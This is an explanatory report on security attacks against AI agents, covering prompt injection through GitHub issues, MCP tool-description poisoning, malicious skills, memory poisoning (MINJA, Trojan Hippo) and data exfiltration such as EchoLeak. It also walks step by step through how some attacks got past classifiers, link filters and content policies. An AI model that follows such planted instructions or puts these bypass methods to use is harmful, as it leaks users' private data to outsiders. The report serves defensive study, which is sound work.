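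| The outsider reads the pull request | The outsider's | None needed | The repository is public |

The pull request named a private repository and disclosed the user's salary and plan to move to South America.

The outsider could not open the private repositories himself, so he got the agent to use its permission for him, which makes the agent a confused deputy. GitHub's access checks all worked. They established that the token (the digital pass the agent presents) belonged to someone entitled to the data, but a token doesn't show whose words led to the call. Simon Willison sees the same weakness in any agent that combines tools acting for the user with text from strangers.

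The Model Context Protocol (2025) security guidance uses "confused deputy" for a different problem, in which a malicious client exploits a proxy server's sign-in procedure to obtain authorization codes without proper consent. Fixing that flaw would not have helped here, because the user had connected the GitHub server deliberately.

The agent had no boundary between text from the public repository and the authority to use the private ones. Its software did not reduce what it could do after it read a stranger's issue. Invariant Labs concludes that GitHub cannot solve this by patching the server. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* also finds no bug in the server, and attributes the exposure to the server operating on the user's account.

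Claude Desktop requires users to confirm each tool call by default, so an attentive user could have refused the third step. According to DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*, the researchers suspect many users choose "always allow" instead. That would be understandable, since an agent working through a list of issues may need dozens of confirmations, nearly all for harmless calls.

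### Credentials scoped to the task

If the user's token had given access only to the Pac-Man repository, GitHub would have refused the third step no matter what the model output. The injection would still have worked on the model, but the agent would have had nothing private to leak.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has rules for tokens, but they would not have produced this outcome. MCP's maintainers released the current specification on 28 July 2026, by which time developers were downloading its main software kits almost half a billion times a month. It was still the latest on 3 September, when Granados (2026) described it in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*.

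The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional. A server reached over the web should follow the specification's procedure if it uses authorization. A server that runs on the user's machine and communicates through standard input and output takes its credentials from the local environment. A server that uses authorization must accept only tokens issued for it and must not pass other tokens along. The July version also requires clients to check which authorization server a response came from, if the response names one, and forbids them from reusing client credentials with a different authorization server.

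These rules stop one server from using a token meant for another. In the GitHub case, the right server received the right token and used it for operations the token permitted, so an agent that followed all the July rules could still have leaked the same data.

Scopes come closer to the problem. A scope is a named permission attached to a token, such as `files:read`, and clients should request only the scopes they need. If a later call needs more, the server refuses it and names the missing scopes. The client then asks for a new token with

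$$S_{\text{new}} = S_{\text{requested}} \cup S_{\text{required}},$$

where $S_{\text{requested}}$ contains the scopes it has already asked for and $S_{\text{required}}$ the ones the refused call needs. The union prevents a client from losing a permission it will want again. The Agentic AI Foundation presents this as support for long tasks whose needs become clear only along the way.

An agent that follows this procedure therefore gains authority as it works and never gives any up. The rule that David C passed on would instead lower an agent's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. Suppose the office assistant starts with permission to read mail, reads the outsider's message and tries to open the Legal folder. The refusal prompts the client to request access to files, and the user may well grant it because the request comes from an assistant she trusts.

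Scopes can also be too coarse. `files:write` does not say which file, and permission to send mail usually covers every recipient. Invariant Labs proposes an additional rule in the agent's software that confines each session to one repository. If $r(c)$ is the owner and name of the repository in call $c$, the software refuses a later call $c_j$ whenever

$$r(c_j) \neq r(c_i)$$

for some earlier call $c_i$. This would have blocked the leak without any judgement about the wording of the issue. Invariant Labs, which sells the software that applies the rule, says the agent keeps full functionality within its authorized boundaries. But a developer who wants to copy a fix from a private repository to a public one needs both in the same session. The rule also applies only to the functions on its list, so data could still leave through a web or mail tool that nobody thought to include.

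Repositories are at least separate from one another, but a single mailbox holds Bob's request, the outsider's message and the confidential correspondence. A token that lets the assistant read one of these normally lets it read the rest.

### Tool descriptions

With MCP, servers supply the tool definitions, and the harness usually puts the definitions from every connected server in the context at once. Each definition includes a name, a description, and a schema that specifies the arguments the tool accepts. Jing and colleagues point out that this text can bias the model's choice of tool before any tool has run.

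In Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025), published on 1 April 2025, Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer gave the name tool poisoning to an attack that hides instructions in a description. They tested it on Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Their malicious server offered a tool for adding two numbers, and the attack ran as follows:

1. Cursor fetched the description and put it in the context. It told the model to read certain files first and include their contents in the call.
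2. The user asked for a sum.
3. The model read a settings file, which can hold credentials for other servers, and a private key for logging in to other computers.
4. It called the tool with the two numbers and put the files' contents in a third argument, a free-text note that addition has no use for.
5. Cursor asked the user to confirm, but its dialog did not show the full arguments and left the key out of sight.

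The procedure included a consent step, but the user approved only an addition and did not agree to send the server the key it received.

A server can also offer a harmless tool description and replace it after the user approves it. Invariant Labs calls this a rug pull and compares it to software package indexes, where an attacker can publish a clean package and add malicious code in a later version.

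The third variant has no close counterpart among ordinary packages. Beurer-Kellner and Fischer connected Cursor to two servers, a trusted one that sent email and a malicious one that was again presented as a tool for adding numbers. The malicious tool's description contained a false rule about how the email tool worked. When the user asked the model to email a named person, it called the trusted tool and entered the attacker's address as the recipient. It never called the malicious tool, so a log of tool calls would list only the trusted server. The wrong address did appear in the call's arguments, where a person or a program could have caught it.

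This works because the harness puts descriptions from different servers into one context, and nothing prevents one server's descriptions from including statements about another server's tools. In the office assistant, a currency converter's description could therefore determine where the agent tries to send the lease, although the harness's check on recipients would still refuse the call.

### Pinned definitions and typed arguments

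Invariant Labs recommends pinning as the remedy for changed descriptions. When the user approves a tool, the client computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any character of the input changes. Call the approved definition $d_0$ and its hash $H(d_0)$. Before using a definition $d_t$ fetched later, the client computes $H(d_t)$ and refuses the tool unless

$$H(d_t) = H(d_0).$$

The pinned definition should include the schema as well as the description, since an attacker can put instructions in either. Ordinary code compares the current definition with the pinned one, and any change leads to a refusal or a new request for approval. Pinning doesn't help if the description was already malicious when the user approved it. It also doesn't cover the code behind the description, which on a remote server can change without the client detecting it. Kim and colleagues count malicious code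 in a tool's implementation as part of the same class of attack. Honest developers also revise their descriptions, and a user who has approved many harmless revisions is unlikely to read the next one carefully.

A signature proves who published a tool definition. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) lists the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, a proposal to attach signatures and fixed versions to tool definitions, among emerging defences. Signing prevents someone else from impersonating a mail tool's maker or altering the tool's description in transit, but a malicious maker can still sign a harmful description.

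In the MCP specification, a tool definition has fields for its name, title, description, icons, schemas and annotations, but none for a version, hash or signature. A server that supports change notices should send one to subscribed clients when its list of tools changes. Since July, each list also indicates how long a client may treat its copy as fresh, which is five minutes in the specification's example. The rules for tools do not require the client to ask the user again when it fetches a tool description whose wording has changed.

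Narrow argument types limit what a model can put into a call, even after it has followed a malicious tool description. If the schema for addition accepts only two numbers and forbids extra fields, the call has no free-text note field that could hold a private key. The numbers also need upper limits, because a long enough integer can encode a file. But in Invariant Labs' experiment, the attacker wrote the schema and included the note field on purpose, so the restriction would have to come from the client or the company that runs the agent.

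If an email tool's schema accepts any valid email address, it will accept an attacker's address. Restricting the schema to the company's approved contacts prevents this. Tool results can be restricted in the same way. A tool that may return only a number cannot return written instructions, but a tool that reads bug reports has to return text, which can contain them.

The July version makes some of these checks easier to apply outside the agent. Requests to web-based servers now carry the tool's name in a header, so a company can block particular tools at a gateway, a program that sits between the agent and the server. Servers can also mark individual arguments to be copied into headers. The tool's maker again decides which arguments to mark, so a company that can't rely on the maker's choices needs a gateway that reads the whole request.

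### What the specification leaves to the client

In the specification, the keyword MUST marks an absolute requirement, and SHOULD marks a recommendation that developers need not follow if they have good reason.

| Rule in the July 2026 version | Strength | Who applies it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat tool annotations as untrusted unless the server is trusted | MUST | Client | How to decide which servers are trusted |
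| Keep a person able to deny tool calls | SHOULD | Client | How to ask so that the person notices a bad call |
| Show the arguments before a call | SHOULD | Client | How to display long or encoded text |
| Validate results before the model sees them | SHOULD | Client | How to recognise a hostile sentence in valid text |
| Sanitize tool outputs | MUST | Server | What to remove; a malicious server can ignore the rule |
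| Request only the scopes an operation needs | SHOULD | Client | How to predict what the task will need |

Servers use annotations to describe how their tools behave, for instance that a tool only reads data or that it can destroy data. According to a March 2026 blog post by the Model Context Protocol's maintainers, clients mostly use annotations to decide when to ask the user for confirmation. A client might run a read-only tool from a trusted server automatically but ask before a deletion. If the client trusted annotations from every server, an attacker could mark a deletion tool as read-only, and the client would run it without asking.

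Accurate annotations would not have prevented the GitHub leak, because listing issues and opening files are read-only operations. The harm came from combining them with a public pull request. The same blog post discusses labels for tools that read private data, take in untrusted content or can send data out, and a rule that no run may combine all three once untrusted text has entered it. Proposals for trust and sensitivity annotations were still drafts in May 2026, and the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), which lists the differences in the July version, does not include them.

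The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification of November 2025 requires applications to obtain the user's explicit agreement before invoking any tool, but states that the protocol cannot enforce this. The July rules for tools recommend that a person always be able to refuse a call. In effect, the specification is an advisory boundary for programmers. A developer can create an enforced boundary by building a recipient check into the client, but a client without the check can still exchange valid messages with every server.

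### How often poisoned tools succeed

AgentDojo places its attacks in tool results, so it measures only one of these routes. *MCPTox* (Wang et al., 2025) tests another, tool descriptions. It uses 353 tools from 45 working MCP servers and about 1,300 test cases, in which a poisoned description tries to make the agent misuse a legitimate tool on the same server. Of the 20 models tested, OpenAI's o1-mini was the most vulnerable, with an attack success rate of 72.8%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, but it was still below 3%. An attack can also fail without the agent refusing it, so the cases without a refusal were not all successful attacks.

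*MCP Security Bench* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers both descriptions and results. Its 2,000 attack instances use more than 400 tools in ten domains, and the agents call real tools through MCP instead of simulated ones. The 12 types of attack include misleading tool names, instructions in descriptions, false error messages and results that impersonate the user. The benchmark combines security and usefulness in one score,

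$$\text{NRP} = \text{PUA} \times (1 - \text{ASR}),$$

where PUA is the share of legitimate tasks the agent completes while under attack and ASR is the attack success rate. The single score can mislead. An agent with 60% utility and a 40% attack success rate scores 0.36, and so does one with 90% utility and a 60% attack success rate. A company whose assistant can open the Legal folder should not be indifferent between the two.

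Both teams found that more capable 2025 models tended to be more vulnerable, which they attribute to models that follow instructions well also following the attacker's. In the Gray Swan tests, however, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra resisted attacks better than their less capable predecessors, so the relationship probably depends on how developers train the models. The 2025 success rates are poor estimates for current products, but they do establish that instructions in a tool's description can redirect an agent as effectively as instructions in a tool's result. Jing and colleagues likewise read *MCP Security Bench* as evidence that such attacks extend ordinary injection through tools.

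### Skills

A skill is usually a file of plain-language instructions, sometimes with scripts. The harness shows the model each installed skill's name and a short summary. When a request matches the summary, the model loads the full instructions and follows them, running commands or scripts with the agent's permissions.

The user installed the skill so that the agent would follow it, so the model is not mistaken about authority when it does. Training a model to ignore instructions in data therefore offers little protection, because any mistake happens at installation.

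In February 2026, VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service owned by Google, published *From Automation to Infection*, an analysis of skills for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. By then it had analysed more than 3,016 skills and found malicious characteristics in hundreds of them. VirusTotal distinguished carelessly written skills, such as those with passwords in the code, from skills built to deliver malware. It judged all 314 skills from one publisher to be malicious.

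An attacker published skills for agents, including one that claimed to provide financial data. Its instructions listed a separate download as a prerequisite, so the package itself contained little that a scanner would flag. On a Mac, that download led to a program that steals passwords and other data. The attack could succeed without a flaw in the agent, as long as the user or the agent followed the setup instructions.

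These figures count skills, not installations, so they don't measure how many people ran the malware. But they show how easily one person can fill a marketplace with plausible packages, which matters for any proposal that users review skills before installing them.

Review has to cover a package's instructions as well as its code. VirusTotal uses a language model to read the whole package and summarise what it does, which can flag a suspicious download that a search for known malware would miss. But an attacker can revise the text that the model reads until the package passes review. A human reviewer is harder to manipulate this way but cannot read thousands of packages closely.

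Even a correct review applies only to the files the reviewer saw. Pinning a package to its hash can ensure that the installed copy is identical to the reviewed one, but the hash doesn't cover a program that the skill downloads later, and the program's owner can replace it at any time. A marketplace could ban skills that fetch code when they run, but this would also exclude many legitimate skills that install ordinary software libraries.

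Skills may become more likely to change between review and use. In July 2026 the Model Context Protocol documentation listed an extension called "Skills over MCP" that lets agents discover and load skills from servers. A skill loaded this way can change after approval, just as a tool description can, unless the client pins the approved version.

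## How does untrusted content get into memory and come back as trusted?

The attacks described so far take effect in the session in which the agent reads the hostile text, but memory lets an attack take effect in later sessions too. Once the office assistant has saved a note based on the outsider's email, the harness can load the note weeks later, in a session where the assistant reads no mail. Someone has to install a malicious skill, whereas an agent that keeps notes on what it reads can save a malicious memory by itself.

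### What agents store and how they retrieve it

Memory takes several forms, which differ in what writes an entry and how the entry gets back into the context.

| Form | What writes an entry | How it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and instruction files | The user, the model through a memory tool, or any program that can edit the file | The harness loads the whole text |
| Vector store | The harness, which cuts past conversations into chunks | The harness loads the chunks most similar to the current message |
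| Summaries and extracted facts | A model that condenses the conversation | The harness loads all of them, or the most similar |
| Records of past tasks | The harness, which saves a request with the agent's reasoning | The model sees the most similar records as worked examples |

A vector store keeps an embedding of each chunk, here a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a whole passage. To find entries for a new message $q$, the harness compares its embedding $e(q)$ with the embedding $e(m)$ of each entry $m$, usually by the cosine of the angle between them:

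$$s(q,m) = \frac{e(q) \cdot e(m)}{\lVert e(q) \rVert \, \lVert e(m) \rVert}.$$

The harness then loads the $k$ entries with the highest scores. The score depends on what an entry is about, not on who wrote it.

An attacker therefore has to get an entry written to memory, and that entry has to score among the top $k$ when the victim's message arrives. With a notes file, the attacker only needs to get the entry written, because the harness loads the whole file. According to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), agents that write and retrieve aggressively do better on long tasks, but this also gives an attacker more openings.

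### How a sentence loses its source

The outsider's announcement that Bob has a new address first enters the context in a tool result, under a header that shows the real sender. A model that reads the header might notice that Bob did not send it.

At the end of the session, the model writes down what may be useful later. Mail headers don't seem necessary in a note about contacts, so the model leaves them out and writes only that Bob's address has changed, along with the new one. The outsider's claim is now recorded as a fact, with the assistant as its author. Some memory software also reconciles new facts with old ones, which may delete Bob's real address.

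A month later, the user asks the assistant to send Bob an invoice. The note mentions Bob and an address, so it ranks high in retrieval and the harness loads it. Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026), in *Trojan Hippo Bench*, point out that memories typically enter the system prompt as background rather than as tool output. Spotlighting and similar defences act on tool results, so they don't cover these memories. Training a model to give the system prompt the highest priority makes the problem worse, because the outsider's sentence is now part of that prompt.

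Rewriting can also make a claim sound more certain. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which a user made a claim in one session and researchers tested the agents in a new one. The stored notes sometimes expressed the claim more confidently than the user had, and the agents relied on the claim less after researchers edited the notes.

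The harness's check on recipients would still stop the invoice, unless the company also lets the assistant update the list of approved contacts from memory.

### Poisoning a memory that users share

AgentPoison, a 2024 attack, planted records directly in an agent's memory or document store. Lin and colleagues report that it succeeded more than 80% of the time with under 0.1% of the store poisoned. But the attacker needed write access to the store, and the records took effect only when a query contained a trigger the attacker had chosen.

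Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, dropped both requirements. Their attack, MINJA, needs only an ordinary account, though it assumes that all users of the agent share one memory. The agents they attacked store past tasks as pairs $(q, R_q)$, where $q$ is a query and $R_q$ the agent's reasoning. For a new query, the harness gives the model the $k$ most similar pairs as examples:

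$$(q_1, R_{q_1}), \dots, (q_k, R_{q_k}), q.$$

On a health-record agent, the attack runs as follows:

1. The attacker asks an ordinary question about one patient and adds a false remark that this patient's data now sits under another patient's number.
2. The agent believes the remark and looks up the other patient. The harness stores the question with that reasoning.
3. The attacker repeats the process with a shorter remark each time. The records already in memory serve as examples, so the agent needs less prompting to make the same mistake.
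4. Eventually the question contains no remark at all, and the harness stores an innocent query paired with reasoning that leads to the wrong patient.
5. A doctor asks about the first patient. The harness retrieves the planted records, and the model copies their reasoning.

Dong and colleagues tested this attack on a health-record agent, a shopping agent and a question-answering agent. Each row below covers nine pairs of victim and substitute. They mixed 10 or 15 attack queries with 30 or 50 queries from ordinary users, then asked 10 or 30 new questions about the victim.

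| Agent and data | Model | Attack queries that produced a malicious record | Later queries misdirected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health records, MIMIC-III | GPT-4 | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| Health records, eICU | GPT-4 | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| Shopping | GPT-4 | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Exam questions | GPT-4 | 100% | 68.9% |
| Exam questions | GPT-4o | 100% | 68.9% |

The averages are 98.2% and 76.8%. On queries that did not concern the victim, the health and shopping agents performed about as well as before, so their other users would have had little reason to suspect anything. The exam agents lost about 10 percentage points.

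### How much do legitimate records protect?

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, argue that these conditions were idealised because a working system accumulates correct records. They ran the attack on a health-record agent, first with an empty memory and then with six legitimate records, two of them about the victim.

| Legitimate records | Attack queries | Records retrieved | Success, GPT-4o-mini | Success, Llama 3.1 8B |
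|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 7% | 0% |
| 6 | 4 | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| 6 | 4 | 10 | 38% | 27% |

The retrieval rule explains much of this. When the agent retrieves only three records, two correct ones about the same patient leave little room for malicious ones. In the last row, memory held six legitimate records and four from attack queries, so the agent was retrieving all ten. The attack still did worse than against an empty memory, which suggests that correct examples help even when the model also sees the malicious ones.

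Sunil and colleagues infer that a hospital with millions of records would be very hard to attack. That does not follow, because a genuine record displaces a planted one only if it resembles the doctor's query more closely. A newly admitted patient may have few such records, however large the store is.

Dong and colleagues' own data support this. When they increased the number of ordinary queries from 25 to 100, success fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on MIMIC-III, but only from 95.6% to 88.9% on eICU, and it hardly changed on shopping. They suggest that MIMIC-III queries are short and similar across patients, so legitimate records crowd out the planted ones.

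The critique's headline drop from 62% to 7% also comes from a narrow test. It covers one pair of patients, uses two to four attack queries where MINJA used 15, and ranks records by edit distance (the number of single-character changes that turn one text into another) instead of embeddings. Dong and colleagues did not attack an empty store either. Other users' queries were added to it during the attack, but none mentioned the victim. MINJA's average success rate is therefore probably too high for a patient with a long history, but the 7% is a poor estimate for other patients.

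### One email to a personal assistant

A personal assistant normally keeps a separate memory for each user, so MINJA's attacker would have to take over the user's account. Das and colleagues study an attack they call Trojan Hippo, in which the attacker only sends an email.

The email contains an instruction to be followed when the user raises a sensitive subject. When she asks the assistant to read the mail, the instruction is saved to memory and nothing visible happens. Later she raises such a subject, for example by giving her income in a question about taxes. The harness loads the planted entry, and the model emails her message to the attacker. Das and colleagues count an attack as successful only if it leaks all the personal information in the message.

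The attacker knows the system prompt, the tools and the memory design, but has no access to the model's weights. A search program writes eight variants of the email per round, for up to 40 rounds, and the best one is then tested on cases that the search never used. The figures below are for a sensitive question asked after 100 harmless sessions, with no memory defence. The GPT-5 test reused the emails optimised against GPT-5-mini, because a full search would have cost too much.

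| Memory | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5, reused emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of notes, loaded in full | 85% | 15% | 5% |
| Mem0, which extracts facts | 80% | 85% | 0% |
| Vector store | 85% | 80% | 70% |
| Recent history kept in context | 100% | 60% | 35% |

On Gemini, the attack's success rate did not decline steadily as the number of harmless sessions grew from 0 to 100, but it did depend on the order of those sessions. In 20 repeats with the recent-history design, 14 runs reached 100% and the others fell well short. These models are older than Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, whose developers report much better resistance to injection, so the percentages may not carry over to current products.

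*MemPoison* (2026), which tested ten agents, seems to contradict the Mem0 row. It found that memories that store text intact were the most vulnerable, while those that store extracted facts were comparatively robust because extraction dilutes the malicious part. The difference may lie in how closely the attacker tuned the text to the model. Das and colleagues optimised every email against one kind of memory, and for Gemini and GPT-5-mini they did so on the model under attack. For GPT-5 they reused the emails tuned on GPT-5-mini, and the results resemble those in *MemPoison*, with 0% for Mem0 and 70% for the vector store. Das and colleagues suggest that Mem0 requires more precisely formatted injections, which an attacker has to optimise against the target model.

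*MemPoison* also found that memory entries written from tool results or other agents' messages corrupted agents more often than entries from user input. Some earlier attacks through tools were less practical. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) notes that one of them, Zombie Agents, needed the agent to store the same text hundreds of times, which simply removing duplicates would prevent.

### Cases in products

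In 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated the attack on ChatGPT. Hostile content that ChatGPT read during a task caused it to save an instruction in its long-term memory. The instruction then loaded in later conversations and made the macOS app send what the user typed to a server Rehberger chose. Deleting the original conversation would not have removed the instruction, because it was stored separately.

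In 2026, Cisco disclosed MemoryTrap, an attack on the memory of the coding agent Claude Code. The vulnerability has since been fixed. Coding agents often keep standing instructions in ordinary files. Any program running with the user's permissions can change these files without going through the model, so a defence that checks only what the model saves won't detect those changes.

Das and colleagues list further demonstrations on ChatGPT and Gemini as real-world attacks, but security researchers carried them out, and the paper describes them as largely proofs of concept that vendors soon patched. They show that the products were vulnerable, but provide little evidence of how often criminals steal data this way. Commercial use of such attacks may be more common. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* cites a report on "AI recommendation poisoning", the manipulation of assistants' memories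 for profit.

### Confirmation, separation and expiry

The harness could ask the user to confirm every write. In the office example, the dialog would show that Bob's address has changed, and a user with no reason to doubt it would probably agree. She could judge the change better if the dialog also showed the email the note came from. Confirmation fails completely when the attacker is the one confirming. The shopping agent that Dong and colleagues attacked stored a record only after the user judged the purchase satisfactory, but MINJA's attacker is also a user and can make that judgment.

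Giving each user a separate memory store would stop MINJA in its basic form, and code can enforce the separation. It would not stop Trojan Hippo, because the hostile email is in the victim's own mailbox. Separate stores for each task would help against Trojan Hippo if notes made while reading mail were never loaded during a conversation about taxes. The false address for Bob would still be loaded, since sending an invoice is a mail task.

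Expiry limits how long a planted entry can stay in memory before it takes effect. Without it, that can be at least the 100 sessions that Das and colleagues tested. But a short lifetime also deletes useful notes, and Dong and colleagues point out that their attacker can plant records just before the victim's query. An agent that rewrites its memories may also renew an entry before it expires.

### Filters and limits on writing

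Another approach is to judge each entry before saving it. Sunil and colleagues used a model to help give each entry a trust score between 0 and 1, which fell as the entry aged. With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 candidate entries, including harmless ones, so the agent had no memory. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 entries, and 54 of the 82 were malicious. All 82 had a perfect score, so a second check at retrieval with a threshold of 0.5 would have removed none of them.

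Dong and colleagues had similar trouble using GPT-4o as a detector. A prompt written for the health-record attack caught 131 of 135 malicious queries on MIMIC-III but none of the 135 on the shopping agent. A general prompt caught 53 of the 135 malicious shopping queries, but on MIMIC-III it also flagged 34 of 50 harmless ones.

Das and colleagues tested rules that do not depend on recognising an attack. They measured utility on seven kinds of task, such as recalling a fact or replying to an email with information from an earlier session. They combined the seven success rates $u_i$ into a harmonic mean, $7 / \sum_i (1/u_i)$, which they treat as zero if the agent fails every task of any one kind. The table gives their results for Gemini 3.1 Pro with a vector store.

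| Rule | Attack succeeds | Mean utility | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 99% | 99% |
| Save only what the user typed | 5% | 89% | 70% |
| Save nothing after reading untrusted content | 5% | 71% | 0% |
| Limit entries to 80 characters | 30% | 89% | 88% |
| Block sending once untrusted content or memory is in the session | 0% | 71% | 0% |

Saving only the user's words to memory looks like the best tradeoff for an assistant that handles a lot of mail, though the agent then forgets its own earlier suggestions and anything it learned from the emails it reads. The rule doesn't work if the model edits its own notes file, because an injected instruction can trigger the edit. The user may also paste in somebody else's text, which would then be saved as the user's words.

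The 80-character limit is weaker than it looks in the table. With the list of notes, attacks on Gemini still succeeded 85% of the time, because an attacker can compress the instruction to fit.

Only the last rule has a proof. The harness marks a session as tainted when the agent reads mail or retrieves an entry written in a tainted session, and a tainted session cannot send anything. If the harness never loses a mark, a planted instruction cannot reach the mail tool. But the rule also blocks the errand with Bob's contract, as David C's rule on privileges would.

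### Signed entries with recorded lineage

In *Memlineage*, Ouyang and Hou (2026) try to keep such a session useful by recording where each memory came from and checking that record only when the agent attempts a sensitive action, such as sending mail, transferring money or running code.

Each memory entry in the system records its writer, the time, a trust level and its parents, which are the earlier entries that were in the context when the agent wrote it. The writer signs this record with a private key. At retrieval, the harness checks the signature and discards any entry that fails, so nobody can alter a trust level or insert an entry without a registered key. A separate tamper-evident log records every entry and deletion.

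Signatures alone would not catch the note about Bob. The assistant really did write it, and its signature is valid. The system therefore computes the trust level of a new entry $c$ from its parents $P_c$:

$$\text{trust}(c) = \max_{p \in P_c} \; \mathbf{1}[w(p,c) > \tau] \cdot \text{trust}(p).$$

Trust levels run from 0 for trusted content to 3 for external content. The weight $w(p,c)$, between 0 and 1, estimates how much parent $p$ influenced the new entry. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the weight exceeds the threshold $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. The entry takes the highest, and so least trusted, level among the parents whose weight exceeds $\tau$. With $\tau = 0.3$ and a weight of 0.9 for the outsider's email, the note about Bob inherits the email's level of 3.

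When the agent later tries to send the invoice, ordinary code checks which memories support the arguments of the call. A policy defines who may authorise each argument. For example, a trusted record or a fresh request from the user could authorise the recipient, but an external email could not. The system can refuse the call, ask the user, or replace the bad address with one from a trusted source. The agent can still use the note to answer a harmless question. If Bob really has moved and announces it by email, the user has to confirm the new address.

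The weights are the weak point. The simplest method gives every parent a weight of 1, which preserves the warning but also marks a note as untrusted when an email was merely present. A second model can estimate the influence more finely, but its estimates may shrink as the agent summarises its own summaries. Ouyang and Hou model this with

$$w_k = 0.9 \times 0.7^{k-1}$$

for the $k$-th rewriting. By the fifth, the weight is about 0.22, below the threshold of 0.3. No parent then counts, and the formula returns 0, so the outsider's claim becomes fully trusted. Raising $\tau$, which sounds like the stricter setting, makes this happen sooner.

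Ouyang and Hou's main result comes from a scripted test without a live model. All three attacks succeeded against an undefended agent. Signatures alone stopped only the attack that planted entries under an unregistered key, while the full system stopped all three. The test confirms that the code follows its rules, but it doesn't measure how often the attacks would succeed against a real model.

The live tests are small. In one, an agent summarised an external document into memory and used the summary in a later session. GPT-5.3-Codex made the malicious call in 5 of 20 trials (25%) without a defence and in none with the full system. With so few trials, the 95% intervals overlap, reaching 16% with the system and starting at 11% without it. Another test used six banking tasks from AgentDojo and an agent set up to trust tool output. Attacks succeeded on all six tasks without the system and on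 none with it. The agent completed four of the six tasks when the system could replace bad arguments, but the benchmark supplied the trusted replacements, and a company would need its own reliable source for them.

The design assumes that the attacker cannot alter the harness, steal a signing key or tamper with the model's weights, and that the harness records every parent. The default setting treats an entry with no recorded parents as trusted, and in Ouyang and Hou's own test the malicious call went through. A stricter setting blocks sensitive actions based on such entries, but it also blocks a reminder that the user dictated herself until she confirms it again.

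Recorded lineage could also help after an attack. If the assistant has already copied the false address into other notes, deleting the original note leaves the others in place. A harness can only remove them all if it has recorded which entries came from which. Lin and colleagues describe a study of agents that learn new skills from old ones. Removing the harmful skills recovered little of the lost performance. Also removing everything derived from them recovered more, though not all of it.

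## How does private data leave through an agent?

An outsider who has planted an instruction in the office assistant's mailbox or memory still needs a way to receive the lease. Security engineers call this step exfiltration, meaning that data the agent is allowed to read reaches someone who is not allowed to have it. Any action whose effects the outsider can observe can carry the data out, so the assistant doesn't need a mail tool.

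### The exits

Private data can leave an agent inside a web address. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a browser sends a website the whole address it requests, and that websites commonly log these addresses. If the model appends the rent from the lease to an address on the outsider's server, and any program requests that address, the outsider can read the rent in his log.

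| Exit | What carries the data out | What the user must do |
|---|---|---|
| Email or chat message | The messaging tool | Nothing, or confirm the call |
| Web request | The harness, or the provider's servers | Nothing |
| Link in the answer | The user's browser | Click it |
| Image in the answer | The user's browser, as it displays the answer | Nothing |
| Link preview | The chat service, which fetches the page to show its title and picture | Nothing |
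| Write to a shared document or public repository | The service that hosts it | Nothing; the outsider reads it later |

Links were an early route for private data to leave agents. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let a phishing email make Copilot search the user's inbox and hide the results in a link as invisible characters. A researcher found the flaw in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed it that July. Amazon addressed a similar flaw in its Q for Business assistant by no longer rendering links.

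Link previews let an agent leak data without anyone clicking a link. In *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, Willison (2024) notes that Slack and Discord fetch any address pasted into a chat, so an agent that posts there can leak data just by replying. An app that posts to Slack can turn off previews for its own messages. According to the security firm PromptArmor, OpenClaw is exposed to this leak by default when used through Telegram.

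Where an agent sends data from determines who could notice the leak. In ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, an email with hidden instructions made the agent collect data from a connected Gmail account and open a URL containing that data. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so it could be missing from both the user's browser and her employer's monitoring, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025.

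### EchoLeak, link by link

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mail, files and chats and loading relevant passages into the model's context. In 2025, researchers at Aim Labs showed that an outsider could steal data from it by sending an employee one email. The employee only had to ask Copilot a question later, without opening the email or clicking anything. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' account of the flaw, which is catalogued as CVE-2025-32711.

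Only employees could use Copilot, but anyone could get text into it by emailing an employee. Microsoft ran a classifier meant to block injections before they reached the model. Aim Labs worded its attack email as a request to the human recipient, with no mention of an AI, and the classifier did not block it.

For the attack to work, Copilot had to retrieve the email when the victim asked her question. Aim Labs wrote a long email with sections on common office topics, so that many different questions would each match some part of it. Copilot put the outside sender's text in the same context as the company's own files. Ravia considers this mixing the core of the attack and names no control that should have prevented it.

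Copilot could not send email by itself, so the attacker had to get the data out through its answer. The attacker's email contained instructions to put the most sensitive item in the model's context into a web address. Microsoft's code removed outside links from answers, but it only recognised the usual notation in Markdown, the formatting language Copilot used. It missed links and images written in Markdown's second notation. The email also contained an instruction not to mention it, so Copilot left it out of the sources it cited.

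**Automatic loading.** A browser fetches an image as soon as it appears in a page. Copilot's page had a content security policy, which lists the sites from which the browser may load images, and the attacker's server was not on the list. But the list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address it received. The browser sent a request to this service, which then passed the data to the attacker's server.

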